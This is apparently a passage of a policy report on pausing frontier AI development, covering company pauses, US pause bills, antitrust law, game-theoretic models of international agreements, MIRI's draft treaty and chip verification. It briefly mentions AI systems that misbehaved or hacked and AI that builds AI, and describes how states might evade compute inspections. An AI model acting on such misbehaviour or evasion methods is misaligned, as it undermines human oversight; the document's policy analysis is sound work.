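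Anthropic delayed the general release of Mythos in April because its leaders worried about how well the model could hack. It gave Mythos to selected corporations first so that they could prepare defences, according to Dispatches' *AI and Its Discontents*. On 31 August the company announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused its riskier kinds of training for several weeks. The next day it released a new model, Claude Fable 5.1.

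These cases show that a company can stop part of its work for a few weeks when its own systems misbehave or look dangerous. Stopping was partly in the companies' interest, since another break-in could have brought lawsuits and stricter laws. The cases don't show that a company would stop for a year to give society time to prepare while rivals took its customers. While OpenAI's largest training run was on hold, its Chinese rival DeepSeek released an experimental model, according to Bloomberg's *DeepSeek Unveils Test Model to Rival Anthropic's Opus 4.8* (2026).

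Anthropic's responsible scaling policy had committed it to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. The company dropped that pledge in February 2026, and under its new policy it would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). The pledge lasted only as long as Anthropic wanted to keep it. But a company can also pause without a formal promise, as Anthropic did with some of its training six months after dropping the pledge.

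### How much time a lone pause buys

Anthropic's new condition makes sense for a company acting alone. If its rivals carry on at the same speed, the time it buys for the world is

delay = the shorter of the pause and the lead over the next developer

Suppose the leading company is three months ahead of its closest rival and pauses for six months. The rival will build an equally powerful model after three months, so the pause delays the dangerous model by only three months. If the company has no lead, pausing doesn't delay the model at all.

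But when two companies are level, neither has a lead, so neither would stop under a rule like Anthropic's. If the next developer were nine months behind, the two could delay the dangerous model by six months by pausing together. A rule that is sensible for each company therefore misses the opportunity for a joint pause.

The formula doesn't account for how a pause might change rivals' behavior. A pause might slow them by embarrassing them or by depriving them of new methods to copy. It might also speed them up if customers, investors and engineers move to them. Nobody has measured which effect is larger, and the pauses of 2026 were too short and limited to show it.

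### Whether the leading companies would stop together

Heads of AI companies often say they would slow down if others did. The findings section of a U.S. Senate bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), collects several such statements. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said in 2026 that he would support a pause if he knew other countries and companies were also pausing. Amodei said he would be "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow down if other countries did the same.

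On 12 September 2026 Amodei went further in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which proposed putting independent evaluators inside the companies, coordinating the pace of development across the industry, and cooperating internationally. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for anyone else. Altman agreed with the essay and pledged to match that commitment, and Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right", according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026). Mark Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, pointing out that Meta had already delayed its Muse model over safety concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). Ten days after the essay, Trump told the UN General Assembly that he would not stifle the technology's growth, according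 to Scripps News.

A company that says it would stop if everyone else did could mean either of two things. Suppose it rates the possible outcomes with one rival as follows (the numbers are invented, and higher is better).

| | Rival stops | Rival continues |
|---|---|---|
| Company stops | 3 | 0 |
| Company continues | 2 or 4 | 1 |

If continuing while the rival stops is worth only 2, the company prefers a joint pause. It will stop as long as it thinks the rival is at least 50% likely to stop too, so the companies mainly need a way to check on each other. If continuing alone is worth 4, because the company could then capture the whole market, it does better by continuing no matter what the rival does, so a pause would require somebody to punish cheating.

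Public statements don't reveal which kind of company is making them, because a company gives up nothing by making the promise while its rivals are still racing. A better test is whether a company accepts a disadvantage before its rivals do. Anthropic's commitment to outside evaluators passes a mild version of this test, though evaluators can observe training without having the power to stop it. Yoshua Bengio told the Security Council that nobody should accept the companies' claim to be trapped in a race, which he called "the product of choices". He is right that people chose to race, but no company can end the race alone.

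### Whether antitrust law stands in the way

If AI companies agreed to pause together, they might violate US antitrust law, a risk that a company pausing alone wouldn't face. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids competitors to make agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. An agreement among the leading AI companies to stop training new models would limit what they offer customers, and courts are usually suspicious of such agreements. Individuals can go to prison for the most serious violations, and customers or competitors who suffer losses can sue for three times their damages.

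Good intentions are a weak defence under antitrust law. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned its members from competing on price. The society argued that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings, but the court replied that it could not justify the ban by claiming that competition itself was dangerous. An earlier case is closer to an AI pause. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the large American carmakers of agreeing not to compete in developing pollution controls, and the companies settled. Their agreement harmed the public, whereas a pause might protect it, but AI companies would have to persuade a judge of that difference.

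The law still allows each company to pause on its own. Companies can also lobby together for a compulsory pause, because the Supreme Court held in 1961 that the Sherman Act doesn't cover joint attempts to obtain legislation. They can describe a planned agreement to the Justice Department and ask whether it intends to sue, although a favourable answer wouldn't bind private plaintiffs. Congress could remove the problem by exempting safety agreements from antitrust law.

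Antitrust law therefore makes a private agreement to pause risky, especially under a president who doesn't want one, and gives a reluctant company a respectable excuse not to join. But it wouldn't prevent a pause that Congress ordered. Even with an antitrust exemption, the companies would have to check that the others were complying and bring in developers that preferred to continue.

### The data centre moratorium bill

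Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the data centre bill in March 2026, with Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez sponsoring it in the House. The announcement from Sanders's office, *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, called it a "reasonable pause" in AI development. The bill would halt construction and upgrades of AI data centres nationwide. It covers any site that companies use to develop or run AI models at scale. It also covers sites that can draw more than 20 megawatts and have either liquid cooling or enough power for very dense racks of computers, so it might include some data centres that do little AI work.

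Construction could restart only after Congress had passed one or more laws setting three kinds of requirements. The government would have to approve AI products before release. Workers would have to share in the gains from AI, and policies would have to prevent it from displacing them. New data centres could not raise electricity bills, harm the environment or receive subsidies, and they would have to provide union jobs and win the consent of local communities. At least one of the laws would also have to expressly end the moratorium.

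Most of these conditions have nothing to do with loss of control. Someone who supports the bill because she fears human extinction would be tying the end of the pause to a dispute about wages. A later Congress could repeal the moratorium without meeting the conditions, but ending it either way would take new legislation. Under the present Senate rules, 41 senators could block that legislation, and a president who supported the pause could veto it, just as they could with the original bill.

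The bill would also require the commerce secretary to prohibit exports of computing hardware for AI data centres, or for training and running AI at scale, to countries without comparable laws. Probably no country would qualify for exports at first. Chip companies would lose most of their AI hardware customers at home and abroad at once, which would give them a strong reason to fight the bill.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

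The bill that Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September (S. 5493 and H.R. 10538) comes much closer to stopping frontier development itself. The Standard (2026) reported that the House version covers systems trained with at least 10^25 operations, a threshold that a new secretary of artificial intelligence would adjust every year. The European Union presumes systemic risk at the same level, but the bill's consequences would be much harsher. During the pause, companies could not train, modify or fine-tune covered systems, or deploy any that they had not yet released.

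Casar said nobody would take away people's ChatGPT, which fits this description because released models could stay in use. But a ban on modifying those models might prevent a company from retraining one to remove a dangerous fault. A well-designed pause would need an exception for repairs, which would give companies a reason to describe ordinary improvements as repairs.

The pause would end when the new department was fully staffed and had written the required safety rules, so its length would depend on people who may not support it. The president would nominate the secretary and the Senate would vote on the nominee. A president who opposed the law could choose someone who wrote weak rules quickly. If the president left the posts empty instead, the pause could continue for years without anyone deciding that it should. By contrast, only Congress could end the data centre moratorium.

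Superintelligence would stay banned after the pause, but the sponsors have changed their description of what the ban covers. When Sanders and Casar announced the bill on 3 September, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, they defined superintelligence to include systems that "match or exceed" human abilities across a broad range of tasks, which existing models arguably already do. Their 23 September announcement, republished in the Orlando Advocate as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, refers instead to systems that exceed human abilities across most domains, and also includes AI capable of destroying or disempowering humanity. The narrower wording makes the permanent ban less likely to cover models now in use, but officials would still have to decide how to measure "most domains".

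Under the bill, only companies with a federal charter could develop advanced AI, and they would have to open their systems and premises to regulators and make their employees available, according to Scripps News. A company that broke the rules could lose its charter and have to surrender its technology to be destroyed. The Standard reported that people who recklessly breach certain provisions could face up to 20 years in prison, and that others could face a ten-year ban from working in the AI industry. The bill would also stop AI systems from building new AI without people, which Casar called "AI building AI".

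The Act would commit the United States to seeking international agreements against superintelligence, and it mentions export controls. But the domestic pause would start immediately. Neither this bill nor the data centre bill makes American companies' obligations depend on whether China or anyone else stops.

### The votes in the next Congress

The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* said in September that the bill faced long odds in the Republican-controlled Congress. After the elections, Representative Yassamin Ansari, one of its original sponsors, called for putting a pause and a superintelligence ban at the top of the Democratic agenda from "day 1". Both pause bills will lapse on 3 January unless Congress passes them first.

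Lau and colleagues gave the Democrats 56 seats in the Senate and at least 259 in the House. The table shows how many Republican votes a pause would need if every member voted and every Democrat supported it.

| Stage | Votes needed | Democratic seats | Republicans needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| House passage | 218 | 259 | 0 |
| Ending debate in the Senate | 60 | 56 | 4 |
| Overriding a veto in the House | 290 | 259 | 31 |
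| Overriding a veto in the Senate | 67 | 56 | 11 |

If Democrats held the 260 House seats that CNA counted, sponsors would need 30 House Republicans to override a veto, rather than 31. Each Democrat who votes against the bill adds one to the number of Republicans needed. If six Democratic senators opposed it, sponsors would need 10 of the 44 Republican senators to end debate and 17 to override a veto.

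The president's position matters more than the 60-vote rule. If Trump agreed to sign a pause, four Republican senators might be enough, and his support would make it politically safer for them to vote for it. If he refused, sponsors would need 67 Senate votes to override his veto, so abolishing the filibuster would do little to help Democrats who want a pause before January 2029.

The new Democratic majority in the House means that committee chairs can now hold hearings on a pause and party leaders can bring it to a vote. A vote would force members to take a public position, but it might also show how few of them want to stop AI. Cross-party interest has so far been mainly in milder measures. ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* reported that ten House members from both parties urged their leaders in September to speed up pending bills on AI oversight.

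### Leicht's case against asking for a pause

In *Press Play To Continue*, Leicht argued the week after the data centre bill appeared that trying to pass a pause would do harm, even by the standards of someone who cares only about preventing catastrophe. He thinks support for a pause comes from the political extremes, but passing one requires the centre. If it passed anyway, he argues, the law would apply only at home and AI development would move abroad. If it failed, the demand for a pause wouldn't help moderates pass something better.

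Leicht argues this because he believes AI development is going unusually well, since progress depends on large data centres that governments can track, several private companies compete at the frontier, and democracies control most of the supply chain. He fears a pause would give up these advantages. *Contra Leicht on AI Pauses*, a reply on LessWrong, objects that a pause is meant to buy time to improve the situation, not to start again with a new set of developers. Leicht accepted that he had not explained this point well. He still thinks a pause would ruin the investment that today's companies depend on, and that other groups, perhaps governments, would then pursue advanced AI by methods that were harder to track.

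#### Support from the extremes and the need for the centre

When Leicht wrote, the main supporters of a pause in Congress were Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez, on the left. Republican Senator Josh Hawley had expressed sympathy with their concerns. Leicht pointed out that earlier ideas shared by the populist left and right, such as a cap on credit card interest, had mostly failed. Moderates see support from both extremes as a sign that an idea is unsophisticated. The same alliance had done well in fights over federal preemption of state AI laws, where it only had to block a proposal. To pass a pause, its members would have to agree on what the law should say.

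Leicht's critic replied that Leicht was assuming a stable political climate when the polling firm Blue Rose Research had reported that AI was gaining salience faster than any other issue. The critic also expects politicians to come to fear AI themselves. *On the Political Feasibility of Stopping AI* similarly argues that people who call a halt too extreme forget how the public would react if it believed the danger was real.

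The election results support the critic's view about the salience of AI, but not yet about a pause. More politicians now want to regulate AI, including some Republicans, and a few new members of Congress support a pause or a ban on superintelligence. But the known supporters of stopping development are still mostly on the left of the Democratic Party, and the November votes on data centres were largely about local costs. People who believe AI is dangerous may also not support a pause. A third of adults in the ABC poll saw a high risk of human extinction, yet the CBS poll found that very few wanted a complete stop. Leicht is still right that a pause needs centrists, because Democrats would fall short of 60 votes in the Senate even if they all supported it.

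#### Whether a pause would be domestic only

Leicht expects a pause to pass, if at all, through a broad coalition of people worried about jobs, wealth, the environment and human survival. Those who fear extinction would be among its weakest members. In a compromise, the coalition might give up export controls or limits on companies' internal use of AI, which matter to those members but not to most of their allies. Politicians would also want a victory before the next presidential primaries. A treaty would take years, so they would pass the domestic part of a pause and promise to deal with other countries later.

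A commenter on the LessWrong post pointed out that the March bill already includes an export ban. Leicht had discussed that ban in his essay and thought it inadequate, because supply chains can move and other countries already have chips. His prediction is also about what would survive negotiations, so a clause in the first draft doesn't refute it, and chip companies would probably target that clause first.

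The critic also argued that a purely domestic pause was unlikely because American national security officials would strongly oppose stopping while China continued, and the president would either veto the bill or negotiate an international pause. Leicht replied that this requires the officials to be influential enough to delay a popular pause for months or years but not to prevent it. He also doubted that 60 senators would support a pause the president opposed, since senators and the president face the same political pressures.

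The elections weakened Leicht's last point. In March, a bill would have needed many Republicans to reach 60 votes, and that many were unlikely to defy Trump. From January, it will need only four. A bill could therefore reach 60 votes while Trump opposed it, and his veto would prevent the domestic-only pause that Leicht fears. This supports only half of the critic's argument, because a veto would not produce an international pause, and Trump has shown no wish to negotiate one.

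#### Whether development would move abroad

Leicht argues that if only the United States paused, chips, money and researchers would gather in other countries, beyond the reach of American voters. Even one country that refused to join would be enough to attract them. He concludes that, unlike most political compromises, a weakened pause would be worse than none. He contrasts this with climate policy, where he thinks activists can welcome almost any cut in emissions.

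The formula for a lone company also applies to a country. An American pause would gain at most the country's lead over the next one, plus whatever time the export ban added by slowing the others down. Leicht's argument is weaker than he suggests for a short pause. Engineers can move within months, and some American companies already have laboratories abroad, but data centres take much longer to build and need chips that the United States could restrict. Over a decade, other countries could make their own chips, which would make his argument much stronger. He doesn't say how long he thinks the move would take, and the pause under either bill could last a few months or many years, so it's hard to tell which bill his argument counts against more.

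Leicht's critic expects the race to end in extinction whoever wins, and so cares little which country leads. On that view any delay is worthwhile, and the critic notes that some people who share it would accept a data centre moratorium on its own. Someone who thinks American companies would handle powerful AI more safely than their foreign rivals should give much more weight to Leicht's warning. The November elections provide almost no evidence about this part of the dispute, which depends on factories, export controls and foreign governments.

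Leicht thinks that only a treaty or an international organisation could solve the problem, and that neither is close. Some critics would oppose even a worldwide pause. In *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (2023), Nora Belrose wrote that such a pause was unlikely, and that the institutions needed to enforce it would increase the risk of permanent global tyranny.

#### Whether the demand helps moderates

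Supporters of a pause often say that it makes milder proposals look reasonable. Leicht answers that a radical flank helps only if there are moderates who share its goals. Democratic moderates such as Mark Warner and John Fetterman attacked the data centre bill within hours, using terms such as "idiocy" and "China First". Condemning the moratorium is an easy way for politicians who want to regulate AI to avoid appearing hostile to growth. Leicht thinks that if moderates did borrow from the pause movement, they would adopt its popular complaints about jobs but not its concern about losing control of AI.

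The critic believes that demanding a pause makes people more aware of the danger and so increases support for other measures against it. For example, Congress might require chips with built-in controls on how people use them.

Events since March give the critic some support. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would prohibit AI from building AI. Lau and colleagues reported in December that Lori Trahan's new version of the FRONTIER Act would add disclosure and audit requirements for the same activity. This looks like a moderate version of a radical demand, and it concerns loss of control, not jobs. Still, Trahan may have added the requirements because the companies themselves had been warning about AI that improves itself. The Hugging Face attack also gave moderates a reason to act unrelated to Sanders. Leicht's claim that the pause movement has no friendly moderates is now too strong,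 but nobody has shown that the movement created these moderates.

### When a weakened pause would be worse than none

The two sides disagree most about how a campaign for a pause might end. A campaign is worth

(chance of a full pause × its value) + (chance of a weakened pause × its value)

where each chance is the amount that the campaign adds. Suppose that a full international pause is worth 100 and a weakened American one is worth −20, because it moves development abroad. The campaign then does more good than harm only if it makes the weakened pause less than five times as likely as the full one. Leicht would expect to exceed that ratio easily. If the weakened pause is worth even slightly more than nothing, the campaign can't do harm in this way, however unlikely the full version is. (All these numbers are invented, and the formula ignores any effect on other bills.)

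The critic disputes both the value and the likelihood of a pause in one country alone. In the critic's view, a pause is such a large demand that Congress would pass one only if politicians widely believed that AI threatened humanity. Politicians who believed this would also insist on export controls and an international agreement, so the obstacles to all three would tend to be overcome together. This is plausible if a disaster involving loss of control leads to the pause, but less so if anger about unemployment does, since a domestic law might satisfy people who had lost their jobs.

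The critic also thinks safety advocates can't prevent the demand by keeping quiet, because stopping AI is an obvious idea that would spread without them. The critic concludes that they might as well join the movement and try to steer it. Leicht agrees that an anti-AI movement will grow either way. He fears safety advocates would have enough influence to attach their cause to it, but not enough to make it accept something as costly and unfamiliar as a treaty. The data centre bill supports his concern, because it combines a warning about human survival with detailed conditions on union jobs.

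Leicht would start with transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protection, then build up independent audits, and finally use what the auditors learn to design narrow laws. The biggest gap in his plan, raised by his critic, is that he leaves open what happens if an audit shows that a model is too dangerous to develop. The FRONTIER Act partly fills this gap by allowing the commerce secretary to suspend a company's work in an emergency. Such a suspension would be a small pause, aimed at one company and based on evidence about its system. But it would face the same problem as any lone pause if a rival were about to build the same thing.

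### Compute overhang

Even a pause that every developer obeyed might lead to a sudden jump in AI capabilities when it ended. If companies stopped training while chips kept improving and piling up, they would create a compute overhang, a stock of computing power that developers could use to train AI but hadn't yet used. Such a jump would leave researchers less chance to find problems in slightly more capable models before much more capable ones arrived.

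Suppose that the computing power available for training doubles every year, and that better methods halve the computation needed for a given level of ability every year. Together these are worth a fourfold increase in computing power each year. If a two-year pause stopped training but neither of these trends, developers could restart with the equivalent of

4 × 4 = 16 times

as much computing power as when they stopped. Without the pause they would have reached the same point after two years of smaller steps. (The growth rates are invented. The real jump would probably be smaller than these rates imply, because researchers improve their methods partly by training large models.)

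The size of the overhang depends on what a pause stops. A two-year moratorium on data centres would leave the stock of hardware roughly where it was, while companies went on training models and improving their methods. Those improvements would gradually give their models the equivalent of four times as much computing power. When the moratorium ended, companies would still need time to build new data centres. The data centre bill therefore carries less risk of a sudden jump than the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, although it does much less to stop AI from becoming more capable in the meantime.

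Leicht lists the current lack of an overhang among the advantages that a pause could destroy. But he also expects a pause to wreck investment in computing, and if investors stopped paying for new chips, fewer would sit idle. Critics of a pause therefore can't rely fully on both fears for the same country at the same time. The size of the overhang would depend on whether companies kept buying chips to run the models they had already released, since many of those chips could later train new models.

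His critic says overhang hardly matters, because AI that can do AI research without people will speed up progress far more than a stock of idle chips would. That makes the objection less important but doesn't remove it, since companies with more chips could also run more automated researchers.

It would be better to end the pause gradually. The yearly adjustment of the threshold in the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act could do this. If the secretary kept the threshold at 10^25 operations during the pause and then quadrupled it once a year, developers would have to wait two years before they could use 16 times that amount. They could still use better methods immediately, so a careful secretary would raise the threshold more slowly. Meanwhile, companies would be paying for chips they couldn't fully use, and the longer the pause had lasted, the more they would gain by lobbying to end it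 at once.

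## Whether rival states could agree to pause

If the United States paused alone, it would gain no more time than its lead over China, the country closest behind. Opponents of a pause often say that the United States cannot stop because China will not. In September 2026 Trump put the lead at a year or a year and a half, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Finke's *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) assumes about seven months. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, thought that a lone American pause might gain around six months. By any of these estimates, Chinese companies could be ahead by the end of a two-year pause.

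The claim about China is ambiguous, however. Chinese leaders might want to keep racing whatever the United States did, in which case no American promise would change their minds. Or they might be racing only because they expect the United States to race. They would then stop if they were confident that the United States had stopped too, and an agreement could help both countries.

### Distrust and temptation

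Two governments deciding whether to pause face much the same choice as two AI companies, except that governments can sign treaties, send inspectors and impose sanctions. Suppose each government rates the possible outcomes as follows (the numbers are invented, and higher is better).

| | Other state pauses | Other state races |
|---|---|---|
| State pauses | 4 | 0 |
| State races | 3 or 5 | 2 |

If racing alone is worth 3, both governments like a joint pause best, but each worries about being the only one to stop. Let p be the probability that the other state pauses. Then

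value of pausing = 4p

value of racing = 3p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + p

so pausing is better when p is above 2/3. A government that puts the chance at 60% will race, although it would prefer a joint pause. Its rival may make the same calculation, and each will then see the other racing and conclude that it was right not to trust it. Game theorists call this an assurance game.

If racing alone is worth 5, perhaps because the winner could dominate the other militarily, the value of racing becomes 2 + 3p. That is more than the 4p from pausing, however likely the other state is to pause, so both governments race and get 2 each when they could have had 4. This is the prisoner's dilemma, in which each government would race even if it trusted the other to pause.

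If China is certain to race, the argument that the United States cannot stop is sound in both games, because racing is then worth 2 and pausing is worth nothing. The usual evidence that China is certain to race is that it is racing now. But the United States is racing too, and both games predict that China would race in that case, so this evidence doesn't show that China would race if the United States paused. A Chinese official could make the same argument about the United States with equally good evidence.

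### What detection changes

States can escape the prisoner's dilemma if they are likely to catch each other cheating. Suppose both sign an agreement and one secretly carries on. With probability d the other side finds out in time, meaning before the cheat has gained a decisive lead, and both go back to racing. Cheating is then worth

2d + 5(1 − d) = 5 − 3d

to a state whose partner complies. Complying is worth 4, so it is the better choice when d is above 1/3. Inspectors would not have to be perfect, or even to catch most cheats.

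Detection also protects the honest side, which gets 2 instead of 0 when it discovers a breach in time. Putting the two effects together, a government should comply if it thinks the chance that its partner will comply is above

2(1 − d) / (1 + d)

When d is 0.5, the required level of trust is 67%, the same as in the assurance game. When d is 0.8, it falls to 22%. Good inspections can therefore replace a lot of trust, though a government that is sure its partner will cheat still has no reason to sign.

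The required d rises with the size of the prize. If winning the race alone were worth 20 instead of 5, inspectors would have to catch cheats in time with a probability above 8/9. Landau-Taylor's warning about telling governments that AI is all-powerful also applies here. A president who believes superintelligence would bring control of the world has more reason to cheat and to expect others to cheat. But if he also believes that nobody could control superintelligence, he will value the prize less.

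### What these games leave out

A disaster could harm both countries no matter which of them caused it. Suppose a government believes that racing carries a 10% chance of a disaster worth −10, whoever is racing, and that a joint pause avoids it. In the prisoner's dilemma above, racing alone is then worth

0.9 × 5 − 0.1 × 10 = 3.5

which is less than the 4 from a joint pause. For this government, the prisoner's dilemma has become an assurance game, although it would still need to be about 78% sure that the other side would pause. If the other government thinks the danger is imaginary, it will race anyway. Persuading one government of the risk is therefore not enough, and could even put that government at a disadvantage.

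Trust becomes harder as more countries are involved. Suppose a state would pause only if it were two-thirds confident that every rival would, and it is 90% confident in each of four rivals. If the rivals decide independently, its confidence in all four is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 66%, just below the two-thirds it requires. In practice their decisions would not be independent, since the United States and China could press smaller countries to join. Scher and colleagues think the two could bring in nearly everyone else. They expect that if the United States and China paused without worldwide enforcement, another developer would catch up within a couple of years.

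The games also treat each country as a single decision-maker. A government could sign in good faith while one of its companies kept training in secret, so it would have to inspect its own industry as well as its rival's. American presidents also change. Under the Constitution, a treaty needs the approval of two-thirds of the senators voting. A president could avoid that vote by making an executive agreement, but the next president could drop it just as easily. Chinese negotiators would know this and lower their estimate of p.

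### How dangerous the race itself would be

The games above give a race a fixed value of 2. *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models what happens inside a race, with several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI then causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

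A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e measures the enmity between them. When e is 1, losing to a rival is as bad as a disaster. If no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself, every team's best choice is

s = μ / (n × e)

up to a maximum of 1, where n is the number of teams. With μ = 1 and complete enmity, two teams would each choose a safety level of 0.5, giving a 50% chance of disaster. Five teams would choose 0.2, and the chance would rise to 80%. If the two teams halved their enmity, they would both take full precautions and the danger would disappear.

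Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also found that the danger increases when teams know more about their own and each other's capabilities. A team that knows it is behind can win only by cutting its precautions, and a leader that knows a rival is close has to cut its own to stay ahead. So although inspectors who revealed that two countries were nearly level might help to keep a pause in place, if the pause collapsed, the countries would race more recklessly than if they had known nothing.

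The teams in the model cannot agree to stop, so the model doesn't help estimate the chance of a treaty. But it does suggest that governments could make a race safer without one. Anything that made losing more tolerable, such as a credible promise to share the benefits of AI, would lower e and give both sides less reason to cut corners on safety.

### The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft agreement

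The most detailed proposal for a joint pause comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Eliezer Yudkowsky founded. In November 2025, Scher and colleagues at MIRI published the full text of an example agreement. It would stop progress towards superintelligence until developers could build it safely, which the researchers say might take decades.

The United States and China would lead the coalition and form its first executive council, which other powerful states could join later. The agreement would prohibit training any model with more than 10^24 operations. Developers using between 10^22 and 10^24 operations would need the coalition's approval and have to accept monitoring. Smaller projects could go ahead freely, and people could keep using existing AI.

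These limits are strict. The prohibition begins at a tenth of the threshold set by the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, and it would rule out training another model on the scale of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model trained with about 4 × 10^24 operations. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model, and better methods keep making models of a given size more capable.

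To enforce the limits, the coalition would have to know where the chips are. Intelligence agencies and police would search for existing chips using sales records, electricity consumption, informants and surprise inspections, while monitors at the few factories that make advanced chips would track new ones. Anyone whose chips had more combined computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep those chips in a monitored building.

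A rough calculation explains the low limit on unmonitored chips. If an H100 performs about 10^15 useful operations a second, 16 of them would need roughly two years to reach the prohibited level of 10^24 operations, which is long enough to make cheating unattractive. They would need only about a week to reach 10^22, so small groups could easily do some training that is supposed to require approval. Anyone who linked 100 such clusters efficiently over the internet could also reach 10^24 in about a week.

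Scher and colleagues would also restrict research on better training methods, because otherwise developers could keep improving AI with the computing power still allowed. Inspectors would check compliance through interviews and whistleblowers. This restriction is probably the hardest part of the plan to enforce, because a researcher can work out a new method on a whiteboard. It would also turn many computer scientists against the agreement, including some who would accept a limit on data centres.

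Countries that refused to join the coalition could face sanctions and lose access to chips, and the coalition would disrupt a dangerous project if necessary. Members would adopt these rules in stages. That approach suits an assurance game, because each side can watch the other carry out a small step before risking a larger one. It is less useful in a prisoner's dilemma, where a state could comply with the easy steps to win trust, then cheat once it was close to gaining an advantage.

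Scher and colleagues believe their plan would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it today, but they admit that the political will does not yet exist. They present the plan as a goal for future policy and as a text that governments could use if they suddenly wanted one. They also concede that it would give up the American lead in AI, expose some secrets to inspectors, cost industry money and create some risk of authoritarian abuse. A president would have to defend all of this to the Senate, and the plan leaves open how anyone would get the votes.

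### Whether inspectors could catch a cheat

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) looked at ways to verify where AI chips are, whether known chips are doing a large training run, and whether a country is showing inspectors the real results of tests on its models. They concluded that many agreements could probably be verified, even if governments need verification very soon. But they assumed substantial political will from the start, and most of the methods they describe would take years of further research.

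The simplest way to check compliance is to let foreign inspectors into data centres to count the chips and install cameras. Governments could start this immediately if they agreed. A less intrusive option is a chip that proves its location by responding to signals from servers around the world. Since no signal travels faster than light, a chip that responds within a hundredth of a second must be within 1,500 kilometres of the server. However, a state that extracted the chip's secret digital key could make another device respond in its place.

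Finding out what the chips are doing is harder. Inspectors could repeat a sample of the work a data centre's operator reports and compare the results, but they would need a computing facility that both countries trusted with their secrets. Scher and Thiergart see more promise in restricting the connections between groups of chips. Chips training a model together constantly exchange large amounts of data, whereas a chip answering users' questions mostly sends text. A group of 128 chips with a slow enough link to the outside could still answer questions but couldn't contribute much to a large training run. This would need only minor changes to existing equipment, plus physical access for the inspectors.

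A secure processor beside each AI chip could also record what the chip does or control which other chips it can work with. Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could design and test one version in under two years and add it to chips already in use. Some researchers would go further and give the parties digital keys to each other's AI infrastructure, so that any party could shut down the infrastructure of one that cheated. Finke hopes this becomes possible but assumes it won't be available, in which case a country's main reason to comply would be its reputation.

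In the example with a prize of 5, inspectors had to catch only slightly more than a third of cheats. They could plausibly do that by physically inspecting large data centres, because a frontier training run needs thousands of expensive chips. They would be less likely to catch a state that spread its training over many small sites, or one that used better methods to train with fewer chips. Scher and Thiergart count both among the main difficulties.

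Verification also involves a trade-off between privacy and delay. Scher and Thiergart point out that more physical access can often make up for missing technology. An agreement signed next year would therefore depend on foreign inspectors entering the most secret buildings in each country's AI industry, while one signed after years of research on verification technology could be less intrusive. Governments can fund that research without agreeing to a pause, and the results would also help them check their own companies. If they don't start the research until they want an agreement, they will have to choose between intrusive inspections and weak ones.

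### How an agreement would end

A government is more likely to sign a treaty if it knows how it could get out. Finke considered this problem for a treaty among China and the NATO countries that would cap the computation used in training. The signatories would raise the cap once they met certain "relaxation conditions". The table gives Finke's ratings of the main options on three criteria: whether the condition tracks the real danger, whether everyone could tell that it had been met, and how much freedom it leaves each state.

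| When the limit rises or ends | Tracks the danger | Easy to verify | Preserves sovereignty |
|---|---|---|---|
| After a fixed time | Low | High | Medium |
| When a state withdraws because of extraordinary events | Low | Low | High |
| When AI causes no serious incidents | Medium | High | Medium |
| When states create a global AI project | Medium | High | Low |
| When safety research and preparation have progressed enough | High | Medium | Medium |

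Ending a pause only after enough progress in safety would match the danger most closely, but researchers don't agree about how much would be enough. A fixed end date is clear to everyone, but developers would spend the last year buying chips and preparing to restart. A condition based on incidents could be manipulated, since someone who wanted the pause to continue could deliberately cause an incident.

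Finke would start with a five-year limit and use that time to set up an organisation to propose the conditions. If the signatories couldn't agree on them after five years, they could extend the treaty for two more or end it. A state could also leave earlier, with four months' notice, in extraordinary circumstances. Finke bases the notice period on the fastest frontier data centre so far, which took about four months to build. If a country outside the treaty obtained enough chips to compete and started on a data centre, members would have time to respond before it caught up.

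This arrangement favours whichever country wants to restart. If one major power refused both an extension and every proposed condition, the pause would end after five years, whether or not anyone had learned to control superintelligence. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act has the opposite default, since a failure to write the rules would prolong the pause. A government would prefer Finke's version to the bill's if it worried more about losing its freedom than about extinction. Finke suggests letting a chosen subset of members approve the next phase, but the United States and China would surely both insist on being in it.

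### An arms treaty that held and one that didn't

Governments have agreed to limit dangerous technologies before, with mixed results. Finke considers the 1991 Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) perhaps the closest precedent for an AI agreement. The United States and the Soviet Union each agreed to cut their long-range nuclear forces to 6,000 warheads on 1,600 missiles and bombers. The United States and Russia, which succeeded the Soviet Union, both met the limits by the 2001 deadline.

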